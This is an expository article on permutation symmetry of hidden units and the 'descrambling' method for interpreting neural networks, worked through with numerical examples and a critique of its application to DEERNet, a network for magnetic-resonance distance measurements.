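# Neuron permutation as an explanation method for convolutional networks

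## Why the order of hidden units is arbitrary

Neuron permutation is a method for interpreting a trained neural network. An analyst reorders the hidden units until the weights connecting them, which look like noise in their stored order, show a pattern. The method depends on the fact that the order of hidden units is arbitrary in most networks, so the analyst can change it without changing what the network computes.

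An artificial neural network turns one list of numbers into another in stages, called layers. The input might be the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and the output a score for each possible label. A layer consists of units, also called neurons, and each unit is one number that the layer produces. To get that number, the network multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products, usually adds a constant (the bias), and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum, which is called the unit's preactivation. A common nonlinear function is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Without a nonlinear function, a stack of layers could be replaced by a single layer.

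Training adjusts the weights in many small steps that reduce the network's error on examples. The units between input and output are "hidden" in the sense that nobody specifies what they should compute. Their weights start out random, and what each unit ends up computing depends largely on those random starting values.

The weights of a layer form a matrix W, with one row for each unit and one column for each input. An analyst can inspect the weights by viewing this matrix as an image, whose rows appear in whatever order the program happens to store the units.

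### Swapping two units

Suppose a network has two inputs, two hidden units, one output and no biases. Hidden unit A has weights 2 and −1, and B has weights −1 and 4. The output is 3 times A plus 10 times B. For the input (3, 1), A has preactivation 2·3 − 1·1 = 5 and B has preactivation −1·3 + 4·1 = 1. Both are positive, so ReLU leaves them unchanged, and the output is 3·5 + 10·1 = 25.

If we now store B first and A second, the rows of the first weight matrix swap places and the hidden layer outputs (1, 5) instead of (5, 1). If nothing else changes, the output weights multiply the wrong units and the result is 3·1 + 10·5 = 53. Swapping the two output weights as well restores the original result, 10·1 + 3·5 = 25. The outputs also match for the input (1, 3), where ReLU changes A's preactivation from −1 to 0. B's preactivation is 11, so the output is 110 in either order. *Find the Lady* (De Sousa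 Trias, Mitrea and colleagues, 2023) describes these two steps for deep networks. Permuting one layer alone will probably alter the output, and applying the same permutation to the incoming weights of the next layer restores it.

In matrix notation the swap is a permutation matrix P, which has a single 1 in each row and column and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying the first weight matrix W₁ by P from the left reorders its rows. Multiplying the second matrix W₂ by Pᵀ (P with rows and columns exchanged) from the right reorders its columns to match. With σ for the nonlinear function and x for the input, the whole proof fits on one line:

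```
W₂Pᵀ σ(P W₁x)  =  W₂PᵀP σ(W₁x)  =  W₂ σ(W₁x)
```

P can move outside σ because σ applies the same rule to each number separately, so shuffling before or after σ gives the same result. *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* (2024) identifies this as the key step. A general rotation would fail here because it mixes units together. PᵀP then cancels because Pᵀ undoes the shuffle. The argument also holds with biases, since each bias moves with its unit. Jacobson (2024) writes of the effect on a network in *Visualization of Permutation Symmetry*, "Nothing's changed except where we've stored things."

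Any reordering works, however many units it moves. A layer of n units has n candidates for the first place, n − 1 for the second and so on, which makes n! = n·(n−1)·…·1 equivalent orderings. For two units that is 2, for ten it is 3,628,800, and for a layer of 128 units it is about 3.86 × 10²¹⁵, a figure that Deng, Shen and Xiong (2026) give in *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries*. Counts for separate layers multiply, so two hidden layers of ten units already have about 1.3 × 10¹³ joint orderings. (Units with identical weights are interchangeable on paper too, so the number of visibly different matrices can be smaller.)

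*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) traces the observation to work by Hecht-Nielsen in 1990 and lists other symmetries that depend on the nonlinear function. With tanh, an S-shaped function that some networks use in place of ReLU, flipping the sign of every weight into and out of a unit leaves the network's output unchanged. With ReLU, the output stays the same if we multiply a unit's incoming weights by a positive number and divide its outgoing weights by that number. For example, if we double A's incoming weights to 4 and −2 and halve its outgoing weight to 1.5, its contribution to the output for the input (3, 1) is still 1.5·10 = 15. Deng and colleagues prove that permutation and positive scaling are the only symmetries of ReLU networks, if a symmetry must be a single rule that is smooth in a suitable sense and works for every setting of the weights.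 A particular network can allow other changes. For instance, if a unit's output is always zero, its outgoing weights do not matter. So in a picture of a ReLU layer's weight matrix, both the order of the rows and their relative brightness are arbitrary.

De Sousa Trias and colleagues tested whether ranking units from largest to smallest total weight could give them a natural order to return to after shuffling. They used a layer of VGG-16, an image network, which they had trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. The smallest gap between two units' totals was around 10⁻⁵, so storing the weights at lower precision scrambled the ranking before it reduced the network's accuracy. They wanted to restore the order because some developers mark ownership of a network by hiding a signature in weights at known places. Permuting the units hides the signature from the usual check without affecting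 how well the network works. The method that did restore the order compared the shuffled units with a saved copy of the original network, so it needed to know the original order already.

### Channels and positions

In the layers described so far, each unit has its own weight for every incoming number. A convolutional layer, the standard component of networks for images, needs fewer weights because it applies the same small filter, perhaps three weights high and three wide, at every position of the image. This produces a map with one number for each position. Each number in the map is the output of one unit, and all the units that share a filter make up a channel. A layer usually has many filters and therefore many channels.

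*Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata et al., 2021) describes the weights between two convolutional layers as an array with four axes: relative horizontal position, relative vertical position, input channel and output channel. The weights for a single pair of input and output channels can be viewed as a small image.

Order matters along the two position axes. Row 5 of a photograph lies next to row 6, and the left column of a filter multiplies the values on the left. For example, the one-row filter (−1, 0, 1) measures how much brighter the right side is than the left, and on the pixels (5, 9, 9) it gives 4. Shuffling its weights to (0, −1, 1) makes a different filter, which gives 0 on the same pixels. *Universal Neural Functionals* (Zhou, Finn and Harrison, 2024) makes the general point that permuting positions along a filter's spatial axis changes the network's behaviour and so is not a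 symmetry.

The order of hidden channels in a convolutional network is arbitrary. Channel 17 is no closer to channel 18 than to channel 40, and a designer can renumber the channels like other hidden units. The input and output keep a fixed order because the red, green and blue input channels come from the camera and each output score belongs to a particular label.

A channel also moves as a whole. Deng and colleagues explain that all positions in a channel share one filter, so nobody can permute them independently. A layer with 64 channels on a 32 by 32 grid therefore has 65,536 units but only 64! (about 1.27 × 10⁸⁹) free reorderings, far fewer than 65,536!. Deng and colleagues also point out a restriction in residual networks, a common design with shortcuts that add the input of a block of layers to its output. The shortcut adds input channel 17 to output channel 17, for example, so the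 input and output must share one channel order. Only the channels inside the block can be reordered independently.

### A convolution as a matrix

It is possible to write a convolutional layer as an ordinary weight matrix, with one row for each unit. The smallest useful case has one channel and four positions on a ring, so that position 4 is next to position 1. Let the filter be (1, 3, 1): each output is three times the number at its own position plus the numbers at the two neighbouring positions. The matrix is

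```
3  1  0  1
1  3  1  0
0  1  3  1
1  0  1  3
```

and it turns the input (1, 0, 2, 0) into (3, 3, 6, 3). Each row is the row above it moved one place to the right, with the last entry coming round to the front. A matrix with this property is circulant. It has n² entries but, as Strang (2018) notes in *ImageNet is a Convolutional Neural Network (CNN), The Convolution Rule*, at most n separate parameters, which is much of the reason why convolutional layers are cheap.

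Real images have edges, and most networks pad them with zeros instead of wrapping them around. *Tight and Efficient Upper Bound on Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers* (2024) compares the two four-position matrices. With zero padding, the entries in the top right and bottom left corners become zero, so the matrix is still Toeplitz (each diagonal is constant) but not circulant.

In this form, the four units are four rows, and the general argument for hidden units applies to them again. If we store them in the order 1, 3, 2, 4 and rearrange the columns of the next matrix to match, the network's output stays the same. But each row is no longer the previous one shifted by one place (the second row is now the first shifted by two), so the matrix no longer looks like a sliding filter. Reordering units in the flattened matrix can therefore hide a convolution or reveal one, even where renumbering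 channels could do neither.

### Directions in a layer

Methods that try to make weights readable often describe a layer by directions. A direction is a weighted combination of units, such as "the first plus the second". Several sets of directions are standard.

Fourier modes are sampled waves. On the ring of four positions they are the constant (1, 1, 1, 1), a slow wave in two versions, (1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −1), and the fastest wave, (1, −1, 1, −1). The usual convention scales each to length 1. The matrix above turns (1, 1, 1, 1) into (5, 5, 5, 5), multiplies both slow waves by 3, and leaves the fast wave unchanged. A filter that is not symmetric would also slide each wave along the ring, which is why the exact theory combines sine and cosine into complex numbers. All circulant matrices of a given size share these complex modes and differ only in their multipliers. The tutorial *Discovering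 Transforms* (2018) derives the Fourier transform from this fact, as the one change of basis that makes all circulant matrices diagonal at once.

With zero padding, this no longer holds exactly. Without the corner entries, the matrix maps (1, 1, 1, 1) to (4, 5, 5, 4), which is not a multiple of the original vector. *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration* (2023) notes that the Fourier results fail in this case.

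Principal components come from data instead of from a ring. For example, the four data points (3, 3), (−3, −3), (1, −1) and (−1, 1) lie mostly along one diagonal. Their autocorrelation matrix holds the average products of the coordinates. The average square of the first coordinate is (9 + 9 + 1 + 1)/4 = 5, the average square of the second is also 5, and the average product of the two is (9 + 9 − 1 − 1)/4 = 4.

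```
5  4
4  5
```

The principal components are the eigenvectors of this matrix, the directions that it only stretches. It turns (1, 1) into (9, 9) and leaves (1, −1) unchanged, so the data have variance 9 along one diagonal and variance 1 along the other. (The average of the points is zero, so mean square and variance agree.)

Whitening removes such differences. Dividing the data by 3, the square root of 9, along the long diagonal and leaving the short one unchanged gives the points (1, 1), (−1, −1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both average squares are 1 and the average product is 0, so the autocorrelation matrix is the identity. Whitened data vary equally in every direction, so any two perpendicular directions can serve as principal components.

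The singular value decomposition (SVD) does for a weight matrix roughly what principal components do for data. It factors the matrix as W = UΣVᵀ, where the columns of V are perpendicular input directions, the columns of U are perpendicular output directions, and Σ is a diagonal matrix of gains (the singular values). Each gain links one input direction to one output direction. For example, the matrix with rows (0, 2) and (3, 0) turns the input (1, 0) into (0, 3) and (0, 1) into (2, 0), so its gains are 3 and 2. The circulant matrix of the ring has gains 5, 3, 3 and 1, and the Fourier modes are both its input and output directions. *The Singular Values of Convolutional Layers* (2018) extends this to a two-dimensional image that wraps round at its edges, where the gains for one channel are the magnitudes of the filter's Fourier transform.

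In *On the limits of neural network explainability via descrambling*, Sule, Spencer and Czaja (2023) use all of these tools to analyse descrambling, a method that transforms the units of a layer until its preactivations are as smooth as possible. They claim that descrambling explains convolutional networks by optimally permuting the neurons. Yet all n! orderings of a hidden layer with n units give the same output for every input, so an analyst who prefers one ordering needs a criterion other than the network's behaviour. This leaves open what a reordering can teach a reader about the network.

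## The descrambling method and the network it was built for

Descrambling selects one arrangement of a layer's hidden units based on the signals the layer produces. Amey, Keeley and colleagues (2021) introduced it in *Neural network interpretation using descrambler groups* for networks that process measured signals, such as an intensity recorded over time. The inputs and outputs of such a network have a natural order, and the method is meant to give the signals between them one too. They tested it on DEERNet, a network that estimates distances within molecules from magnetic measurements.

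### Inserting a matrix and its inverse

A network with two layers of weights computes Y = F₂W₂F₁W₁X, where X holds the inputs (one per column) and F₁ and F₂ are the nonlinear functions. A matrix P multiplied by its inverse is the identity, so we can insert the pair anywhere without changing the result:

```
Y  =  F₂ W₂ F₁ P⁻¹ (P W₁ X)
```

The analyst examines the part in parentheses, where PW₁ is the descrambled weight matrix and PW₁X holds the transformed preactivations. P⁻¹ undoes the transformation before F₁ acts. Amey and colleagues compare this to wiretapping, since the analyst reads the signal in new coordinates while the network continues to use the original ones. Unlike a permutation, a general rotation does not commute with the nonlinear function, so the analyst cannot replace the original network with the rotated one.

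Amey and colleagues assume that every layer has some matrix P that makes its signals clear to "a competent human". They want P to be linear, so that transforming the sum of two signals gives the sum of the transformed signals, and invertible, so that no information is lost. Such matrices form a group, meaning that the product of any two, or the inverse of any one, is also in the set.

The group should contain the permutations, since the arbitrary order of the units is the original problem. But permutations alone are difficult to search. DEERNet's hidden layer has 80 units after some trimming, which gives about 7.2 × 10¹¹⁸ orderings, and an optimiser cannot move between them in small steps. Because "discrete optimization is hard", Amey and colleagues chose a continuous group, the proper rotations, which are the orthogonal matrices with determinant 1. A rotation of 80 units depends on 80·79/2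 = 3,160 real numbers, all of which an optimiser can adjust gradually. They also argue that rotations suit physical signals, which often have several equivalent forms related by an orthogonal transformation. For example, a signal's cosine transform carries the same information as the signal.

Proper rotations include only half of the permutations. Exchanging two units is a reflection, with determinant −1, so a proper rotation can exchange them only by also flipping a sign, as when it turns (5, 1) into (−1, 5). Sule and colleagues include the other half by allowing all orthogonal matrices.

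### The smoothness criterion

To choose among rotations, Amey and colleagues score each one by the squared length of the signal's second derivative along the unit index. They compute the derivative with a Fourier method that treats the first and last units as neighbours. A simpler version uses second differences, calculated as the sum of the values of a unit's two neighbours minus twice the unit's own value.

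Suppose that four units on a ring have preactivations (0, 2, 1, 1) for some input. The second differences are 3, −3, 1 and −1, so the score, which is the sum of their squares, is 20. If we reorder the units to get (0, 1, 2, 1), the second differences become 2, 0, −2 and 0, and the score falls to 8. A rotation can lower the score further because it can change the values as well as their order. Some rotation turns this vector, which has length √6, into four equal numbers of about 1.22, which score 0.

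A rotation can flatten any single signal in this way, so a perfect score on one input means nothing. The same P has to serve all the inputs at once:

```
minimise  ‖D P S‖²     where  S = W_k F ⋯ F₁ W₁ X
```

S holds the preactivations of layer k, with one column for each input, and D takes the second derivative. The double bars with the exponent stand for the sum of the squares of all entries. In practice, X is the entire training database. Amey and colleagues expect that a transformation that smooths every signal in a large collection will probably also make the signals physically meaningful. This assumption is reasonable for a network that works on recordings over time, but it could be wrong.

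The criterion applies to the signals, not the weights. A column of PW₁ is the layer's response to an input that is zero except at one time point. If the training data contain no such isolated spikes, the column can stay jagged even when the signals are smooth. Amey and colleagues regard this as an advantage, because a layer can produce intelligible signals without smooth weights.

Without a constraint on P, the minimisation has the useless solution P = 0, which turns every signal into zeros and so makes it perfectly smooth. Requiring P to be invertible rules out P = 0, but we could still make the score as small as we liked by scaling P down, since multiplying P by 0.1 cuts the score by a factor of 100. Restricting P to rotations prevents this because rotations preserve the length of every signal.

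### Searching with the Cayley transform

If an optimiser changed the entries of P freely, P would soon stop being a rotation. The Cayley transform prevents this by building P from an antisymmetric matrix Q, which becomes −Q when its rows and columns are exchanged.

```
P  =  (1 + Q)⁻¹ (1 − Q)
```

With two units, Q has a single free number q in its top right corner and −q in the opposite one. Working out the formula gives

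```
P  =  1/(1 + q²)  ×   1 − q²    −2q
                       2q      1 − q²
```

For q = 0 this is the identity. For q = 1/2 the rows are (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), and for q = 1 the matrix is a quarter turn. Every value of q gives a proper rotation, so the optimiser can vary q without any constraint. (A half turn would need an infinite q, so the search can approach it but never reach it exactly.)

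The matrix exponential of Q would also give rotations, but Amey and colleagues rejected it because its derivatives take a lot of computation and it loses numerical accuracy. They used the Cayley transform instead, which gave them a short formula for the slope of the score with respect to Q. They passed this formula to a standard quasi-Newton optimiser, which estimates curvature from earlier slopes. The data enter the formula only through SSᵀ, a table with one row and one column per unit, however many inputs there are. A program can build this table in batches, so hardware that can train a network can also descramble it. Sule and colleagues describe the search as starting from P = I, or "no explanation", and improving from there.

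### What DEERNet computes

DEER stands for double electron–electron resonance. To measure a distance in a protein, chemists attach two magnetic tags to it and record how they interact. The recorded signal oscillates, with a frequency proportional to 1/r³ for tags at distance r, so doubling the distance makes the oscillation eight times slower. A sample contains many copies of the molecule in slightly different shapes. The measured signal Γ(t) is therefore a mixture:

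```
Γ(t)  =  ∫ p(r) γ(r, t) dr
```

Here γ(r, t) is the known signal for a single distance and p(r) is the share of molecules with that distance. Real recordings also contain noise and a slowly decaying background. Computing Γ from p is easy, but recovering p from Γ is an ill-posed problem, which means a little noise in Γ can change the answer drastically. Conventional programs regularise the problem, for instance by assuming p is smooth.

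DEERNet learns the reverse step from simulated examples (100,000, according to the paper's 2019 preprint, also titled *Neural network interpretation using descrambler groups*). The simplest version takes 256 time points and applies a weight matrix W₁, an S-shaped nonlinear function, and a second weight matrix W₂. A final nonlinear function keeps the 256 outputs positive, since they represent probability densities at 256 distances. Dropping the singular values that contributed little reduced the link between the two matrices to 80 dimensions. The columns of W₁ are ordered by time and the rows of W₂ by distance, so only the 80 dimensions between them are scrambled.

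The raw W₁ looked like noise. After descrambling, it showed an interlocking wave pattern, which Amey and colleagues took as a sign that the layer converts frequencies. To check, they applied Fourier transforms to both sides of the matrix, which gives a table of how strongly each input frequency contributes to each output frequency. For a circulant matrix, the table would be diagonal.

The table for DEERNet had three features. High input frequencies contributed almost nothing, as in a low-pass filter that removes noise. A notch at frequency zero removed the non-oscillating background. The remaining entries followed a cubic curve instead of the diagonal, as if the layer took the cube root of each frequency and moved waves at 1, 8 and 27 to 1, 2 and 3. Amey and colleagues connect this to the physics, where the frequency is proportional to 1/r³ and its cube root is therefore proportional to 1/r.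 All three operations are linear, so a single matrix can combine them.

For the second layer, they minimised both the second derivative of the signals leaving the first nonlinear function and the second derivative of W₂ itself along the link. The W₂ term smooths the weights, unlike the criterion for the first layer. The descrambled W₂ mapped fast oscillations to short distances and slow ones to long distances, as the physics requires.

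An SVD of the descrambled W₂ then gave slightly distorted sinusoids as its input directions and distorted Chebyshev polynomials as its output directions. The Chebyshev polynomials are a family that begins 1, x, 2x² − 1, 4x³ − 3x. Between −1 and 1, they oscillate within fixed bounds, and those of higher degree oscillate more often. DEERNet used lower degrees than a 256-point grid could represent, which limits how jagged its output can be. Amey and colleagues suggest that this is how the network regularises the problem, but they could not explain why it uses Chebyshev polynomials in particular. The final nonlinear function turns the polynomials into patterns of peaks.

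They add that the SVD is informative only after descrambling, because "singular vectors of a scrambled matrix are scrambled too". This is true of only one side of W₂. If the raw matrix is UΣVᵀ, rotating the link gives W₂Pᵀ = UΣ(PV)ᵀ, which changes the input directions V but leaves the output directions U unchanged. An SVD of the raw matrix would therefore have shown the polynomials too. The sinusoids appear only after a step that rewards smoothness, so there is more reason to suspect that they are an artefact.

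Sule and colleagues found the polynomial pattern with a simpler method. They computed the principal components of the second layer's preactivations, without searching over rotations, and the leading five looked like a family of orthogonal polynomials. They then shifted and rescaled the components and compared them with the first 20 Chebyshev polynomials. Each component overlapped mainly with several polynomials of neighbouring degree, so the components match the family more than they match individual polynomials.

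### Checks on the interpretation

Amey and colleagues called the network "completely interpreted" and tested the claim by building a replica without a neural network. They replaced the first layer with two standard digital filters, a notch filter at frequency zero and a low-pass filter, with cut-offs chosen to resemble the Fourier picture of W₁. They replaced the frequency rescaling and the conversion to distances with a single matrix T, which they obtained by regularised least squares from pairs of known distance distributions and the signals that the physics predicts for them.

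On a simulated recording with a known distance distribution, the filters removed the noise and the background, and T returned a distribution reasonably close to the true one. Across a large database of inputs, the replica sometimes matched the network only after its filter bands were adjusted by hand. Amey and colleagues say that these adjustments always had a physical explanation.

The replica is good evidence that filtering followed by a linear conversion can solve the problem, but weaker evidence that DEERNet solves it that way, because T came from the physics rather than the network's weights. A regularised matrix fitted to the same pairs should work about equally well whatever the second layer does. The filters come closer to testing the interpretation because the descrambled weights guided their design.

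DEERNet estimates its uncertainty using 100 networks, each trained separately from a different random start. Amey and colleagues found the same interpretation in all of them, apart from overall signs, the phases of the waves and circular shifts along the link. The criterion cannot fix the signs or the shifts, because shifting a pattern on a ring or reversing its sign leaves it just as smooth. The agreement makes it unlikely that the pattern depends on the random starting weights. However, all 100 networks learned the same task and went through the same smoothing, so the agreement cannot separate the effects of the task from those of the smoothing.

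### A deeper network and a different criterion

The preprint's supplement also covers a DEERNet with three layers of weights. The first and last resembled those of the smaller network, but the middle one, after descrambling, passed waves of some frequencies and inverted others. Amey and colleagues proposed an explanation from group theory. Orthogonal matrices fall into two separate sets, with determinants 1 and −1, and no continuous path leads from one to the other. Training changes the weights in small steps, so a network that started in the wrong set could never reach the other. They suggested that the middle layer provides a bridge between the two sets.

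As a test, they looked at the determinant of the middle weight matrix and found it negative, as they had predicted. But this matrix lies between two hidden layers. If we swap two units in either layer, two rows or two columns of the matrix swap places and the determinant changes sign, while the network still computes the same function. The sign therefore depends on the arbitrary order in which the program stored the units, so it cannot confirm the hypothesis.

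The supplement's other example is a network that removes noise from speech recordings. Its input is 1,032 numbers, which give the strength of 129 frequencies at eight successive moments. Such data need not be smooth from one frequency to the next, so Amey and colleagues needed a different score. They first averaged the weights over the eight moments and saw that the layer weakened some frequencies more than others. They then looked for the rotation that maximized the squared diagonal entries of PW, so that each transformed unit would correspond to one input frequency.

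Only about half of the matrix's norm (its overall size) ended up on the diagonal, where it formed a gentle low-pass filter. The rest was on parallel diagonals belonging to the other moments, and Amey and colleagues left its exact function to specialists. They designed the criterion to display a hypothesis they already had about the layer. They say that users can choose their own criterion, and mention periodicity, locality and entropy among the alternatives.

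### Limits and later uses

Amey and colleagues found it "discomfiting" that they had needed so much expertise to recognise what the descrambled matrices did. A non-specialist might still see nothing in the wave pattern of W₁, although the group points out that nobody could read the raw matrix. They recommend first using other methods to find out what a layer does, then descrambling it to see how it works. They also limit their claim about the 100 networks to small networks like DEERNet, which is 256 units wide with at most ten layers. Larger networks might learn different strategies, though the group had not yet seen this happen.

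They present the method as one for fully connected layers, in which every unit has its own weight for every input. They write that convolutional layers are easier to interpret because they "inherit partial order from the convolution stride", the step by which the filter moves across the input. The order is only partial because it applies to positions but not channels. They thus designed descrambling for layers with no order, and Sule and colleagues later extended it to convolutional networks.

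Other later work has stayed close to DEERNet. In *Neural networks in pulsed dipolar spectroscopy*, Keeley, Choudhury and colleagues describe a second generation of the program, with 512 inputs and outputs, six layers of weights and a different nonlinear function. They use the earlier interpretation to justify design choices. For example, they argue that the simulated backgrounds in the training data need not be exact, because the network only has to learn to filter them out. They also attribute the network's ability to ignore stray echoes in real recordings to the filter. These are plausible extrapolations, but the evidence for the filter comes from a smaller network with a different design. The paper treats the question of how DEERNet works as answered and calls the network "translucent", but later admits to "only limited understanding" of how it avoids the instability of the exact inverse.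 Keeley's doctoral thesis, *An application of artificial intelligence to a linear inverse problem* (2024), presents descrambling as a way to explain a network's decisions after training.

Sule and colleagues returned to the original two-layer network and descrambled its first layer in four ways. Three were gradient searches that differed in their starting point or in how they set up the problem. The fourth computed P directly from the principal components of the preactivations, using a closed-form solution of the smoothness problem. The four descramblers looked quite different, but the descrambled weights were nearly identical, with the same notch at frequency zero. In the raw matrix, 79% of the norm lay outside a band of low output frequencies. The gradient searches reduced that to between 5% and 8%, and the direct calculation to about 1%.

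## Why the optimum pairs principal components with Fourier modes

The direct calculation works because the smoothness problem has an exact solution. Sule and colleagues derive it in a preprint last revised in September 2024 and, according to Sule's list of publications, published in *Applied and Computational Harmonic Analysis* in 2025. The best P maps the direction in which the preactivations are largest overall to the smoothest possible wave along the units, the next largest direction to the next smoothest wave, and so on.

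### Rewriting the score

The score is ‖DPS‖², where S holds the preactivations, P transforms them and D takes second differences. The trace of a matrix, written Tr, is the sum of its diagonal entries, and the sum of the squared entries of any matrix M equals Tr(MᵀM). So

```
‖DPS‖²  =  Tr(SᵀPᵀDᵀDPS)  =  Tr(PᵀDᵀDP · SSᵀ)
```

The second step uses the fact that moving the first factor of a product to the end does not change the trace. Sule and colleagues point out that the resulting expression is the Brockett function, Tr(PᵀAPB) with symmetric A and B, which also appears in graph matching (pairing the nodes of two graphs).

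In the rewritten criterion, DᵀD depends only on the number of units and the choice of derivative, while SSᵀ contains everything the criterion uses from the network and its data.

Both matrices have perpendicular eigenvectors. Those of DᵀD are the Fourier modes of the ring, and the eigenvalue ω of a mode is its score when scaled to length 1. On a ring of four units, ω is 0 for the constant mode, 4 for each of the two slow waves and 16 for the fastest wave. For example, the preactivations (0, 2, 1, 1), whose score was 20, have a squared length of 6, which splits into 4 on the constant mode, 0.5 on each slow wave and 1 on the fastest wave. Multiplying each part by its ω and adding gives the same score, 4·0 + 0.5·4 + 0.5·4 + 1·16 = 20.

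The eigenvectors of SSᵀ are the principal components of the preactivations, and its eigenvalues are the squared singular values θ² of S. Let the columns of T be the Fourier modes, ordered from smoothest to roughest, and let the columns of U be the principal components, ordered from largest to smallest eigenvalue.

Any orthogonal P turns each principal component into a mixture of modes. If r is the share of component j's squared length that P puts on mode i, the score is the sum of ω·θ²·r over all pairs of a mode and a component. Since P preserves lengths and right angles, the shares of each component add up to 1, and so do the shares that each mode receives.

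A table of shares with this property is always an average of permutation matrices, so no mixture can beat the best one-to-one pairing. Finding that pairing only requires sorting. Suppose a component with θ² = 9 sits on a mode with ω = 16, and a component with θ² = 1 sits on a mode with ω = 4. Together they cost 9·16 + 1·4 = 148. Exchanging them reduces the cost to 9·4 + 1·16 = 52. We can repeat such exchanges until the largest component is on the smoothest mode and the smallest on the roughest. This is the rearrangement inequality, and it gives

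```
P  =  TUᵀ          minimum score  =  θ₁²ω₁ + θ₂²ω₂ + … + θₙ²ωₙ
```

Uᵀ measures how much of each principal component a signal contains, and T draws the matching wave at that height.

Sule and colleagues prove the result by another route. They first drop part of the constraint on P, which gives a lower bound on the score, and then show that TUᵀ reaches the bound. (Their formula for the minimum has ω² where the derivation requires ω.)

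The solution depends only on the two rankings. Replacing second differences with first differences, or with the Fourier derivative that Amey and colleagues used, changes the values of ω but not their order, so the best P stays the same. The choice of derivative can still affect a gradient search that stops early.

### A layer with two units

On a ring of two units, both neighbours of each unit are the other unit, so the second differences of (a, b) are 2b − 2a and 2a − 2b. The smooth mode (1, 1) has ω = 0 and the rough mode (1, −1) has ω = 16.

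Suppose one input produces the preactivations (3, 0) and another produces (0, 1). The first has second differences −6 and 6, whose squares sum to 72, and the second has 2 and −2, whose squares sum to 8, for a total of 80. Swapping the two units leaves the total at 80, so no permutation can improve it.

SSᵀ is diagonal with entries 9 and 1, so the principal components are the two units themselves and U is the identity. The best P is then T:

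```
P  =  1/√2  ×   1    1
                1   −1
```

It turns (3, 0) into (2.12, 2.12), which scores 0, and (0, 1) into (0.71, −0.71), which scores 16. The formula for the minimum gives the same total, 9·0 + 1·16 = 16.

Every other orthogonal matrix puts some share r of the large component on the rough mode, and the same share of the small component on the smooth one. The score is then 16·(9r + 1 − r), or 16 + 128r. Doing nothing gives r = ½ and a score of 80. The worst choice, r = 1, gives 144.

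### How many solutions there are

The best P is never unique. Reversing a wave's sign leaves it equally smooth, so each of the n columns of T can have either sign. In the example above, changing the second column from (1, −1) to (−1, 1) keeps the score at 16 and changes the determinant from −1 to 1. The same change works for any number of units, so Amey and colleagues could restrict their search to proper rotations without lowering the best possible score.

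Repeated eigenvalues allow more freedom. Apart from the constant mode and, if the number of units is even, the fastest one, Fourier modes come in pairs with equal ω, such as a sine and a cosine of the same frequency. Any rotation within a pair gives two waves of that frequency with a different phase and leaves the score unchanged. A layer with 80 units has 39 such pairs and therefore 39 angles that the criterion cannot determine. Sule and colleagues build each pair from combinations of cosine and sine. (The two lines of their formula are the same wave as printed. One should be cos + sin and the other cos − sin.)

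The free angles account for the differences in phase among Amey and colleagues' 100 networks. They also account for the circular shifts, because shifting a pattern along the ring changes each wave's phase in proportion to its frequency.

Two principal components of the preactivations can also be equally large, in which case any rotation of the two is an equally good pair. If all the components are equally large, SSᵀ is a multiple of the identity and every orthogonal P has the same score.

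### Large samples

In practice, S comes from a finite set of inputs. Theorem 1 in the preprint covers a fixed network as the number N of independently drawn inputs grows. If the autocorrelation matrix C of the preactivations over the whole input distribution has distinct eigenvalues, then there is a sequence of best descramblers, one for each N, that converges with probability 1 to TUᵀ, where U now holds the eigenvectors of C. Other sequences of best descramblers may not converge, because the signs of the eigenvectors could keep flipping as N grows.

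The proof divides the score by N, which does not change where the minimum is. SSᵀ/N is then an average over inputs, so it approaches C as N grows, by the law of large numbers. The Davis–Kahan theorem limits how far the eigenvectors of SSᵀ/N can be from those of C. The bound is proportional to the sampling error divided by the smallest gap between the eigenvalues of C.

When the gap between two eigenvalues of C is small, a small sampling error can turn their principal components a long way. If C has 9 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, an error of 0.1 in both off-diagonal entries turns the components by 0.7 degrees. If the diagonal entries are 5.1 and 5, the same error turns them by almost 32 degrees. Two components with similar eigenvalues can therefore look quite different in two samples from the same network, even though Theorem 1 applies.

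C is an autocorrelation matrix, computed without subtracting the average from the data. If a layer's preactivations are always close to (5, 1), the first principal component points roughly in that direction, and the descrambler turns the average signal into two nearly equal numbers of about 3.6. The smoothest mode may therefore represent a constant offset rather than variation between inputs.

### White and noisy inputs

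Theorem 2 adds an assumption about the numbers that enter the layer. They have mean zero and are white, so they vary equally in every direction. The layer has at least as many inputs as units, and its weight matrix W = UΣVᵀ has distinct singular values. The autocorrelation matrix of the preactivations is then WWᵀ, and its eigenvectors are the output directions U of the weights themselves. Applying the best descrambler gives

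```
PW  =  TUᵀ · UΣVᵀ  =  TΣVᵀ
```

The output directions cancel, and the Fourier modes replace them. For an input x, the descrambled layer takes the dot product of x with the first input direction, multiplies it by the largest gain, and scales the smoothest Fourier mode by the result. It does the same with the second input direction, the second-largest gain and the second-smoothest mode, and so on, then outputs the sum of the scaled modes.

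For instance, the matrix with rows (0, 2) and (3, 0) has gain 3 for the input (1, 0) and gain 2 for (0, 1). After descrambling, its rows are (2.12, 1.41) and (2.12, −1.41), so the input (1, 0) produces two equal numbers and (0, 1) produces two opposite numbers. Apart from their signs and heights, these shapes would be the same for any other two-unit layer that meets the theorem's conditions, whatever it had learned.

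Sule and colleagues argue that requiring distinct singular values is no real restriction, since an arbitrarily small change to the weights can separate two equal values. That is correct, but nearly equal values still make the components unstable, as the bound in Theorem 1 implies. Some layers also have equal singular values by design. For example, the circulant matrix built from the filter (1, 3, 1) has gains 5, 3, 3 and 1.

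Real signals are rarely white, so Theorem 3 considers a signal with white noise added. The layer receives s + ξ/α, where s is the signal, ξ is noise that varies equally in all directions and is independent of the signal, and α is the signal-to-noise ratio. A small α means strong noise. If we multiply everything by α, which has no effect on the best P, the autocorrelation matrix of the preactivations becomes

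```
WWᵀ  +  α² W E[ssᵀ] Wᵀ
```

E[ssᵀ] is the autocorrelation matrix of the signal alone. As α shrinks, the second term disappears and the result approaches that of Theorem 2, with an error proportional to α².

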